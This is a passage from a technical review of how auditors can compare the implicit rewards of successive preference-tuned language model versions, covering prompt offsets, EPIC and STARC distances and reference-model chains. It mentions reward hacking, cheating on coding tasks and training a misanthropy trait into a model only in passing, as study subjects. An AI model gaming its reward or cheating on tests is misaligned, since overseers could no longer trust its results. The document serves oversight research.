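A second experiment tested whether training can improve the offsets. The researchers trained reward models from two small versions of the open model Qwen3 on 5,239 prompts with four rated responses each. One group of models learned each prompt's mean rating and the rating differences between its responses. A second group learned the differences but got mean ratings shuffled across prompts, and a third got no mean ratings. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the first group selected responses rated 0.11 points higher than the second group's and 0.12 higher than the third's. The third group ranked responses to the same prompt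 most accurately, at 76.1 per cent against 75.3, but selected worse responses overall. Better selection may not lead to a better language model, though. In a preliminary comparison, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on the raw and centred selections and detected no difference.

Preference tuning discards all the information in these prompt offsets. Tuning the same reference model on a reward model's raw scores or on its centred scores leads to the same best policy. Ranking responses to different prompts by implicit reward is therefore unsafe. Centring the implicit rewards of two versions loses no information about the reward's offsets, because those offsets never affected the policies.

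### Reward models that differ by more than offsets

Experiments show that two reward models trained on the same preferences can differ by more than offsets and scale, so an auditor who removes both may still find different functions.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to combine several reward models so that a policy could not exploit the errors of any one of them. The median or minimum of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own offset for a prompt, so the researchers added a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two rewards in each training pair towards zero. This makes the scores comparable between models, but it adds no information about which prompts have better answers.

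They then pretrained five copies of T5, an early Google language model, from different random seeds. They trained five reward models from each copy, giving 25 for each task and model size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preferences. On Reddit summaries, for example, the models with 770 million parameters averaged 69.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.7. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses to a prompt, they disagreed more than half the time. Neither an offset nor a positive change of scale can alter which response scores highest, so these models had learned different preferences.

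Sixteen responses probably include several near-ties, so small differences between models could explain many of the disagreements. But the models also agreed less on how to rank a policy's responses as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

These models are small and old, but *Poolwise* reports a similar result for newer ones. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model with the same settings, the copies ranked 15 to 19 per cent of response pairs differently.

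Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same data. The models are ten output layers trained on one shared, frozen network, a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. On each of four test sets, the variance of the ten scores for a single response averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about 2. The reward gap between two responses to the same prompt also varied widely across the models, so they differed by more than offsets. Ten models with identical preferences and different scales would also produce different gaps, so the gaps don't establish the disagreement about preferences that Banerjee and colleagues infer from them. Eisenstein and colleagues' test gives stronger evidence because it looked at which response ranked first.

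Two versions of a model can differ in their centred rewards even when the developers made no deliberate changes. To interpret such a difference, an auditor would need to know how much centred rewards vary between training runs on the same data.

### Ratings and satisfaction labels

Labels for individual responses can determine the offset. If a model learns to predict ratings, shifting all its scores for one prompt away from the ratings increases its training loss, whereas the same shift would not change the Bradley–Terry loss.

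This works only to the extent that ratings are comparable across prompts, so that a 3 for a poem means the same as a 3 for a legal answer. Differences between prompts account for about 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in HelpSteer, but almost none in HelpSteer2. The datasets also differ in where the responses came from, who rated them and how, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski couldn't separate these causes. A reward model trained on ratings could therefore learn offsets that reflect the rating procedure as much as the quality of the answers.

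In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead inferred labels from users' replies in WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge how satisfied each user was with a response, based on the user's next message. After discarding unclear cases, they had 186,000 responses labeled from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). They trained reward models to predict these labels so that scores for different prompts would lie on one scale.

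They tested this on 948 responses to different prompts, measuring how often a response that satisfied its user scored above one that did not. Their models did significantly better than reward models trained on preference pairs. The test labels came from the same pipeline as the training labels, which favours models trained on those labels.

The approach assumes that different users with different requests express satisfaction in the same way, and that a language model can read it correctly. But some users complained when a chatbot rightly refused a harmful request, so Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find and correct about 572 labels based on such complaints, roughly 0.3 per cent of the data. This small correction had a large effect on how their smaller model scored refusals. Without it, the model's accuracy on test cases where refusing was right fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent, while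 its accuracy on harmless prompts, where the right response was to help, rose from 72.0 to 97.0 per cent.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included the larger WildReward model in their selection test. The responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other reward models, and centring its scores lowered that average by 0.165 points. They also used half the prompts to fit formulas that converted the six models' scores into predicted ratings. On the other half, they found no clear improvement over the raw scores.

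## When two versions have the same implicit reward

An auditor comparing two versions has to decide how closely their implicit rewards must agree to count as the same. Under a strict definition, almost any update looks like a changed objective, but with a loose one the auditor can miss a real change.

### Three strengths of sameness

Let r₁ and r₂ be the implicit rewards of the two versions. The strictest criterion for treating them as the same is that they belong to the same reward class, meaning they differ only by a prompt offset f(x). The difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt is then equal under r₁ and r₂.

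The rewards are in the same class up to scale if one positive number c may also multiply all of them:

r₂(x, y) = c × r₁(x, y) + f(x)

This also ignores how strong the preferences are overall, but it preserves their relative strength because c must be the same for every prompt. If the gaps for legal questions doubled while those for cooking questions stayed the same, no single c would fit both.

The two rewards have the same ranking if, for every prompt, they put the responses in the same order. The gap between two responses' rewards can therefore grow from 0.01 to 10 without changing the ranking.

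The table compares five sets of rewards for the responses A, B and C from the earlier example. Each row uses reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with β = 1.

| Rewards of A, B, C | Closest match with the first row | Tuned probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | identical | 0.784, 0.173, 0.042 |
| 6, 5, 4 | same reward class | 0.784, 0.173, 0.042 |
| 2, 0, −2 | same class up to scale | 0.919, 0.075, 0.007 |
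| 1, 0.9, −1 | same ranking | 0.626, 0.340, 0.034 |
| 0, 1, −1 | none | 0.360, 0.587, 0.053 |

A ranking of answers is not enough to determine which of two policies is better. For example, one policy might always answer B, while another answers A half the time and C half the time. If the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1, both policies average 0. If the rewards are 1, 0.9 and −1, the ranking is the same, but the first policy averages 0.9 and the second still averages 0. Any model that samples its answers mixes them in this way.

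*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what different kinds of data reveal about a reward. Judges who never make mistakes reveal only the order of the options, but if their mistakes exactly follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, unlimited comparisons also reveal how far apart the options' rewards are.

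Rankings are still convenient for comparing reward models whose scales are unrelated. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses Kendall's τ to compare how several explicit reward models rank the same 7,530 items as answers to one prompt. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

### With one reference, the same reward means the same policy

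Suppose two versions have the same reference model and the same β, and their implicit rewards are in the same reward class, so they differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x). The reference cancels, and for each prompt, version 2's probabilities are version 1's multiplied by a single factor, exp(f(x)/β). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the factor must be 1 and the two policies are identical. Conversely, identical policies have identical log-ratios, so their implicit rewards are in the same class.

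With a shared reference and β, the strict criterion therefore tests whether the two versions behave identically. A new version fails if it solves more mathematics problems, or if it opens slightly more replies with "Certainly". The choice of reference does not matter, because the reference cancels. An auditor would learn at least as much by comparing the two versions' probabilities directly. The criterion also does not meet the requirement that an objective should change only when the model's goals do.

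Allowing a change of scale helps only a little. Setting r₂ = c × r₁ + f(x) gives:

π₂(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x)^(1−c) × π₁(y|x)^c

Setting c = 0 gives the reference model, c = 1 gives version 1, and c = 2 gives the policy in the third row of the table, which has moved further from the reference in the same direction. Varying c traces a path through version 1, and another version matches it only if it lies on that path. Training on new data is very unlikely to keep a model on the path.

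### With different references, different policies can share a reward

The cancellation fails when each version has its own reference model. Version 2 here is the tuned model from the earlier example in which the worst answer was the most common one in the reference model. Its rewards (1, 0 and −1) and β = 1 are the same as version 1's.

| Response | Reference 1 | Version 1 | Implicit reward 1 | Reference 2 | Version 2 | Implicit reward 2 |
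|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.450 | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.173 | −0.550 | 0.3 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.042 | −1.550 | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.027 |

Every answer's implicit reward is 0.523 higher in version 2. This difference is a prompt offset, so the two implicit reward functions are in the same reward class, even though version 2 gives the worst answer about four times as often.

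Tuning multiplied the odds of A over C by e², or about 7.4, in both versions. Version 1's odds rose from 2.5 in its reference model to 18.5 after tuning, and version 2's rose from 0.4 to 3.0. In general, two versions with the same β have the same reward class exactly when, for each pair of responses, tuning multiplied the odds by the same factor in both versions.

In this case, "same implicit reward" means that training pushed both models equally hard in the same direction, though they may still behave differently. The rewards match only if the auditor measures each version against its own reference instead of measuring both against one.

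### EPIC: a distance for partial agreement

Real versions will almost never match exactly, so an auditor needs to measure how far apart their rewards are. Reinforcement learning researchers had the same problem with rewards for robots and games. They usually trained a policy on each reward and compared the policies' behaviour, which is slow and can mislead. For example, suppose a user ranks three options A, B, C, but a system has learned the ranking A, C, B. An agent trained on either reward will choose A, so the difference shows only when A is unavailable.

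Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which needs no policy training. It has two steps. The first puts each reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, into a standard form:

R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

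Here γ is the discount on future rewards, and S, S′ and A are randomly drawn states and actions. The added terms cancel any potential shaping, the change to rewards for single steps that leaves the best policy unchanged. The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and converts it to a distance:

distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. It ignores scale because a correlation does.

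For a language model that gives one response to one prompt, the state is the prompt x and the action is the response y. Nothing follows the response, so γ = 0 and two of the added terms vanish. The standard form becomes:

r(x, y) − average of r(x, Y) over a set of responses Y to the same prompt

This is centring. For single responses, EPIC therefore amounts to centring the rewards for each prompt and correlating the results.

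Suppose a cooking question and a legal question have three answers each, and version 1 has centred rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for both questions. Version 2 from the table above has the same centred rewards, so ρ = 1 and the distance is 0. Version 3 agrees about cooking but has rewards of 0, 1 and −1 for the legal answers. The products of the six pairs of rewards from versions 1 and 3 add up to 3, and the squares add up to 4 for each version, so ρ = 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. The distance is √(0.25/2), or about 0.35.

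Skipping the centring would hide most of this difference. If both versions gave every legal answer an extra 5 points, the raw rewards would have a correlation of 0.98 and a distance of only 0.11. Gleave and colleagues proved that, when distance is computed from raw correlations, adding offsets to the starting states (the prompts, in a language model) can push the distance between any two rewards towards 0 or towards 1.

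EPIC has its own weakness when an auditor pools many prompts, because prompts with large reward gaps dominate the correlation. Suppose the cooking rewards are 1, 0 and −1 in both versions, while the legal rewards are 0.1, 0 and −0.1 in one version and −0.1, 0 and 0.1 in the other. The two versions rank the legal answers in opposite orders, yet the EPIC distance between them is only 0.10. Computing a separate distance for each prompt exposes the reversal but misses changes in the scale of one prompt's rewards relative to another's.

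### What a small distance guarantees

A distance between two rewards is useful if a small value implies that optimising one instead of the other does little harm. Regret measures this harm as the reward lost by following a policy that is good for the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues proved an upper limit on the regret of optimal policies, which for single responses is 16 × K × the size of the reward × the EPIC distance. K is a number large enough that neither optimal policy gives any response with more than K times its sampling probability.

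For language models, K is so large that the limit is useless. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If an optimal policy always gives that response and the auditor's sampling produces it with that probability, K is at least 10³⁰.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances with stronger theoretical guarantees. A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance puts both rewards into a standard form, divides each by its size and measures how far apart the results are. In one version, the standard form subtracts the value of the current state under a fixed policy from the reward and adds the discounted value of the next state. With single responses there is no next state, and the value of a prompt is the average reward of that policy's responses to it, so this standard form also reduces to centring.

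STARC distances are zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order by average reward. For single responses, this is the same as being in the same class up to scale. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved two further results for any STARC distance d, in environments with finitely many states and actions:

- If reward 2 rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ loses, under reward 1, at most a constant times d. The loss is a share of the range between the best and the worst policy's average reward.
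- Some such switch loses at least another constant times d.

A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

Versions 1 and 3 illustrate the worst case. Under version 3's reward, a policy that always answers A and one that always answers B both average 0.5 across the two questions. Under version 1's reward, switching from A to B lowers the average from 1 to 0. The best and worst possible averages are 1 and −1, so the switch loses half the range, even though the versions disagree about only one pair of answers.

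EPIC has neither property in general. One reason is that it distinguishes between rewards that differ only in how they spread the same expected reward over random next states, which doesn't affect any policy's average reward. This problem disappears for single responses because there is no next state. EPIC is then equivalent to a STARC distance, provided that every response can be sampled.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. Regret in these tests and theorems concerns only average reward, but a tuned language model is also penalized for moving away from its reference model, so the scale of the reward matters.

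### Ignoring scale is safe only when β is free

A tuned policy depends on the reward only through r/β, so an auditor can ignore a change in the reward's scale if β can change by the same factor. If β is fixed, changing the scale changes the policy.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general form of this for policies that choose actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their value. At a fixed temperature, which corresponds to β, such a policy determines the reward, including its scale, up to shaping and the spreading of reward over next states. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that two rewards lead to the same policy of this kind if and only if they differ by at most these two transformations.

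An auditor who uses EPIC could miss a serious weakening of a model's preferences. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C shrink from 1, 0 and −1 to 0.1, 0 and −0.1, while the reference probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and β stays at 1. The EPIC distance is 0, but the tuned probabilities change from 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042 to 0.535, 0.290 and 0.175, so the model gives the worst answer about four times as often. If C is a dangerous answer, the auditor should not report this as no change.

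Developers would have produced exactly the same probabilities by keeping the original rewards and raising β from 1 to 10. Ignoring scale would then give the right answer, because the reward did not change. Only someone who knows both values of β can tell the two explanations apart and estimate c, the factor by which the gaps grew or shrank. Reporting c with the distance keeps the scale information that the correlation removes.

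### Which prompts and responses count

Every distance between rewards depends on the prompts and responses at which the auditor compares them. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward they designed to defeat their own method, EPIC. In a simulated maze, an agent had to go round a wall to reach a goal. The "Mirage" reward was identical to the true one except near a distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.017 on the movements of a random agent and below 0.0001 on those of an expert agent. Yet a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. On a mixture of random and expert movements, which reached the distant spot more often, the distance rose to 0.397.

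A language model can have a mirage too. Suppose β = 0.1 and there is a fourth response, D, which the reference model gives once in a million times. If the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1 and the reward of D is 3, the best policy answers D 99.9 per cent of the time. An auditor would almost never see D in samples from the reference model but would see it in almost every sample from the tuned version. This is a reason to compare two versions on responses from both of them as well as from their references. Even then, the comparison covers only the prompts the auditor chose.

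Sampling very widely causes a different problem, which is that EPIC's first step scores combinations of states that may be impossible, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that a learned reward was never trained on such cases, so its values there are arbitrary. Their variant, DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could occur. In two simulations, of multi-agent navigation and a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that DARD can still give a positive distance to rewards that differ only on impossible transitions, and that it has no proven limit on regret.

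For language models, the counterpart of a teleporting robot is a response that either version would almost never produce, such as random characters. The log-ratio for such a response can be computed, but it compares two tiny probabilities that training may have changed only by accident. Centring on random characters would still remove the prompt offset exactly, but any accidental change would shift the reward of every real response to that prompt.

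Sample coverage also matters. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) argue in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when the data cover only a small share of the possible transitions. A grid of 100 cells has at least 10,000 transitions between cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In language, data cover a far smaller share of the possible transitions.

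*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that an explicit reward model's measured error tracked policy regret more closely when the test used five responses per prompt instead of two. Part of that improvement may come from having more test data. With two responses per prompt, centring the rewards leaves only one number per prompt, the difference between the two rewards.

Sampling noise can also make equivalent rewards look different. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated the STARC distance between a reward in Reacher, a simulated robot arm, and a copy that differed only by potential shaping. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90 because noise adds to the distance. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the original, so the order was still right. An auditor should therefore measure the distance between two rewards known to be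 equivalent and use it as the baseline.

### Distances between successive versions

Few researchers have tracked rewards over a series of versions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) does so for automated systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a simulated robot on it and revises the code based on the result. After each of five rounds, the researchers measured the EPIC distance between the best reward so far and the reward supplied with the task. On ten robot-arm tasks, the distance was about 0.2 for three of the four systems and about 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards.

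Revision did not bring the rewards closer to the supplied one. Of 40 combinations of system and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. Distance was also almost uncorrelated with the robot's score, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of simpler movement tasks.

These results do not contradict the theorems, which concern what policies earn under the rewards. The robots trained for a limited time, so a reward that is easy to learn from can lead to better performance than one closer to the target. The robot-arm tasks were also scored by success rate, not by the supplied reward. The researchers compared the rewards on the movements of a competent policy, which leaves out many of the situations robots meet while learning. Still, a shift of 0.06 in EPIC distance, the largest average rise on the robot-arm tasks, is by itself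 a poor guide to what will happen to behaviour.

*Se-DPO* reports token rankings based on implicit rewards measured during training. The researchers first ran ordinary DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with β = 0.1 and 2,000 preference pairs. They saved 15 evenly spaced checkpoints and computed the implicit reward of every token in 200 fixed samples. All the checkpoints had the same reference model and β, so by the identical-policy result, two of them had the same reward class only if their probabilities were identical.

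The fifth of tokens with the largest implicit rewards overlapped by 56 per cent between early and late checkpoints. Two randomly chosen fifths would overlap by 20 per cent on average, so the early ranking already contained much of the later one. This measure uses only the size of each token's reward, so it could miss a reversed preference. For example, a token whose reward flipped from +2 to −2 would keep its place.

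A second probe tracked the weights that Se-DPO gives to tokens. A small network computes these weights from the size of the implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty about the next token. The fifth of tokens with the highest weights at the start overlapped with the final top fifth by only 33.6 per cent.

Much of the movement in the implicit rewards seems to be noise. The variance of a token's implicit reward over the later checkpoints had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's uncertainty at that point in the text. Where many next tokens are plausible, small changes in the policy move the log-ratio a lot. The noise in neighbouring tokens was also nearly independent, with a correlation below 0.05. Independent errors partly cancel in a sum, so the reward of a whole response should vary less, relative to its size, than the rewards of its tokens, provided the tokens'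 real contributions mostly have the same sign.

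## The choice of reference model over a chain of updates

The checkpoints in the *Se-DPO* experiment came from one training run and shared one reference model. Successive releases rarely do. Between two releases, developers may fine-tune on new examples, run several rounds of preference tuning or pretrain a new base model. An auditor then has to choose which earlier model's probabilities to divide by, and a bad choice can make an unchanged reward look weak or even reversed.

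### The same version against three references

An auditor can measure each version against the model its own preference tuning started from, measure both against one common ancestor, or measure the new version against the one it replaces. The two versions from the previous section show how far the results can differ. Developers tuned both with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for answers A, B and C at β = 1. Version 1 started from probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and version 2 from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

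Suppose the developers made version 2's starting point by further fine-tuning version 1's starting point on supervised examples with many answers like C. Version 1's starting point is then a common ancestor of both versions. The table gives version 2's log-ratios under each choice of reference model.

| Answer | Version 2's probability | Against its own starting point | Against the common ancestor | Against version 1 |
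|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.529 | 0.973 | 0.057 | −0.394 |
| B | 0.292 | −0.027 | −0.027 | 0.523 |
| C | 0.179 | −1.027 | −0.111 | 1.439 |

Version 2 has a reward gap of 2 between A and C when measured against its own starting point, which is the gap the developers trained. Measured against the common ancestor, the gap is only 0.17, so version 2 appears to have almost no preference between them. The extra supervised fine-tuning had divided the odds of A over C by 6.25, and preference tuning then multiplied them by 7.4, so the two changes almost cancelled.

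Using version 1 as the reference reverses the ranking. Preference tuning changed the odds by the same factors in both versions, so its effect cancels out, leaving only the difference between the two starting points (−0.916, 0 and 0.916) plus an offset of 0.523. An auditor who took these numbers for version 2's objective would conclude that version 2 prefers the worst answer. Version 2 still answers A more than half the time, but it answers C more often than version 1 did.

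EPIC distance, which ignores scale, doesn't help here. The log-ratios against the common ancestor are at distance 0 from the reward that the developers trained, because they are a scaled-down copy of it. The log-ratios against version 1 are at distance 1 from that reward, the value for exact opposites.

These log-ratios are all valid, but they answer different questions. Each version's own starting point is the right reference for checking whether the developers trained towards the same reward. A log-ratio against a common ancestor also includes all the changes made before preference tuning, while one against the previous version isolates the change that users will notice.

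### Log-ratios add up along a chain

The three choices are connected by a simple identity. Suppose a model π₀ becomes π₁, then π₂, and so on up to πₙ. The log-ratio of the last model to the first is the sum of the log-ratios of the steps, because every intermediate probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

log(πₙ/π₀) = log(π₁/π₀) + log(π₂/π₁) + … + log(πₙ/πₙ₋₁)

This holds for any kind of training. It becomes a statement about rewards if every step is a round of preference tuning that starts from the previous model, uses it as the reference and reaches its optimum. Round i then has a reward rᵢ and a penalty weight βᵢ, and its log-ratio is rᵢ/βᵢ minus the logarithm of its partition function. Adding up the rounds gives:

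log(πₙ/π₀) = r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ + … + rₙ/βₙ − an offset for each prompt

A single round of tuning from π₀ would have produced the same final model if its reward divided by its β equalled the sum of that ratio over every round in the chain.

Each round's reward is weighted by 1/β in the total log-ratio between the last model and the first, and β varies a great deal in practice. *WildTrace* (2026) used a β of 5 when it re-ran the DPO stage of Olmo 3, an open model. That is fifty times the DPO paper's default, so a reward gap in that round would add only a fiftieth as much to the total as the same gap in a round at the default. If the rounds had different values of β, no single β converts the total back into the units of every round's reward.

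The sum can also hide a reversal. Suppose round 1 trains rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for responses A, B and C at β = 1, and round 2 trains the opposite rewards, −1, 0 and 1, at β = 2. Dividing each reward by its β and adding the rounds gives 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If π₀ gives the responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final model gives them 0.662, 0.241 and 0.097. Measured against π₀, the final model seems to have the round 1 objective at half strength. Only the log-ratio against the round 1 model shows that round 2 reversed the reward.

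### Resetting the reference in each round

Developers who repeat preference tuning can keep the original reference model throughout or reset it after each round. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trained a model to explain what features inside other language models represent, reset it. The first round of DPO used the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. The resulting model then generated new preference data and served as the reference for the second round. In such a chain, each version's reference model is its immediate predecessor.

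Resetting the reference model each round makes the effects of the rounds accumulate. If developers run k rounds with the same reward and the same β, the total is k × r/β, the same as one round at β/k. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1 at β = 1, the probability of C falls from 0.2 to 0.042 after one round, 0.007 after two and 0.001 after three. An auditor who measured each model against its predecessor would find the same reward every time, even as the policy moved closer to always answering A.

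With a fixed reference, the rounds don't accumulate. Each round's optimum depends only on π₀ and the current reward, so nothing remains of the earlier rewards. The log-ratio between successive models is then a difference of rewards:

log(π₂/π₁) = r₂/β₂ − r₁/β₁ + an offset for each prompt

Suppose an auditor finds that this log-ratio is the same for all responses to a prompt. If the developers kept the reference fixed, the reward hasn't changed. If they reset it to the earlier version, the second round's reward was the same for all of the responses. The two models alone can't distinguish these cases, so the auditor has to know which reference the developers used.

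*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes the choice as one between two training targets. With a fixed reference, developers maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If they reset the reference at each step, the penalty limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the original model, so the chain moves towards maximising reward alone.

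Developers have a reason to reset the reference model to the latest policy. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which the base model needs at most about six samples, on average, to produce a best response. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, then drives the probability of that response close to zero, even as the average reward rises, and may need exponentially many steps to recover. Penalising divergence from the base model doesn't prevent this. Resetting the reference does in their theory, because developers can penalise each step heavily and still reach the best policy over many steps. Huang and colleagues note that ProRL and DeepSeek have used resets, and they show that the method behind the Kimi models has the same effect implicitly. Resets can happen inside a single training run, so an outsider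 may never see the intermediate references.

Resetting the reference also preserves mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy preferences distort one round's policy, that policy becomes the next reference and its bias passes into the next objective. In the formula, an error in one round's reward stays in the sum unless a later round happens to cancel it. With a fixed reference, a later round that reached its optimum would remove the error.

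*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested both arrangements while training traits such as misanthropy into Qwen3-4B-Instruct over repeated cycles of DPO. When every cycle restarted from the initial model and used it as the reference, the trait did not grow from cycle to cycle. The fixed-reference formula predicts this, although restarting from the same weights may be enough to explain it.

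The equivalence between k rounds at β and one round at β/k assumes perfect optimisation. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resetting the reference model led training on Reddit summaries to flatter regions, where small changes in the weights reduce reward only slightly and the reward model was more accurate. Real policies can therefore depend on the sequence of updates as well as on the summed reward.

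### The chain in an open recipe

Most developers publish only the final model, but the Allen Institute for AI also releases intermediate models for its OLMo and Tülu families. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists such chains for OLMo 2 at four sizes, for Olmo 3 and for Tülu 3. Anyone can use these models to compute the log-ratio of every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the stages for Olmo 3 at seven billion parameters, including the three for its Instruct model, which the developers optimised for conversation.

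| Step | Training | How the log-ratio relates to a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base to supervised fine-tuned | Imitation of example responses | No β, so any scale is a convention |
| Supervised fine-tuned to DPO | About 260,000 preference pairs | Reward divided by β, up to an offset |
| DPO to final | Reinforcement learning with checkable answers and no KL penalty | No β, so any scale is a convention |

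"The implicit reward of Olmo 3 Instruct" could therefore mean the log-ratio for any of these steps, or for several together. The most familiar reading compares the DPO model with the supervised fine-tuned one, but that leaves out the last stage, so it does not describe the model people use.

Olmo 3 also has a Think model, optimised for explicit reasoning. It comes from the same base as Instruct but has its own supervised fine-tuning and its own DPO stage, with about 200,000 pairs. Neither model is the other's predecessor, so an auditor comparing them can measure each DPO model against its own supervised fine-tuned model, or both final models against the base. The RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, have only the base as a reference.

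Other developers use a different order. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. Comparing a final model with its immediate predecessor would therefore isolate the effect of reinforcement learning in OLMo 2 and of the alignment stage in Apertus.

### What the reference hides

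The implicit reward reflects only what preference tuning changed, so it can miss values that a model acquired earlier. There is good evidence that models acquire many of their values before preference tuning.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked models' expressed opinions during fine-tuning and preference tuning. The researchers fine-tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 base models on either WildChat or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, then preference-tuned them with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. At regular intervals, they sampled five answers from each model to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 92 per cent of a sample of 100.

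Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the stance of the model's answers. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with most of the rise in the first 9 per cent of training. With Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed and that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings of the training data, as about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

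Preference tuning on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, changed the model's stances much less. With DPO, no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change moved by more than 0.13. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal for all three methods, which slightly understates it, since PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 and SimPO raised it by 0.27. They attribute the small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses in a pair mostly differ in style and seldom in the opinion they express.

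Two versions could come from the same base model, one fine-tuned on WildChat and the other on Alpaca, and then go through the same preference tuning. The first would tend to stay neutral about immigration and the second to support it. If preference tuning barely changed either tendency, their implicit rewards, each measured against its own version before preference tuning, would be close to each other on the answers where the versions differ. Measuring both against the base model would show the difference, but it would also include everything else that supervised fine-tuning taught, such as answering questions at all. Comparing only well-formed answers to the same prompt, and centring the rewards, removes some of these other effects.

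Preference tuning can change a model's opinions if the preference data favor one side. Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then marked one side as preferred. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO shifted Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. The log-ratio to the fine-tuned model would reflect such a change.

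Their test of β gives a reason not to rely on the 1/β weights. With PPO, a larger β kept the model closer to its reference, as the formula predicts, but they report that with DPO a smaller β did. This is probably because DPO's gradients are proportional to β, so a fixed amount of training at a small β stops well short of the optimum.

A similar pattern appears in much larger models. In 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models. The results were very similar on tests of refusals, unsafe responses, cheating on coding tasks and decisions in ethical dilemmas. The team does not extend the claim to other model families and says it may not hold for later Geminis. If it holds, an implicit reward measured against the supervised fine-tuned model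 would reveal little about where Gemini's safety behaviour comes from.

### A new base model

When developers pretrain a new base model, the old and new versions no longer share a base. An auditor can still use the old base as the reference for both. By the chain identity, the new version's log-ratio to the old base is its log-ratio to its own base plus the new base's log-ratio to the old one. The second term includes every difference between the bases that comes from pretraining, from factual knowledge to spelling.

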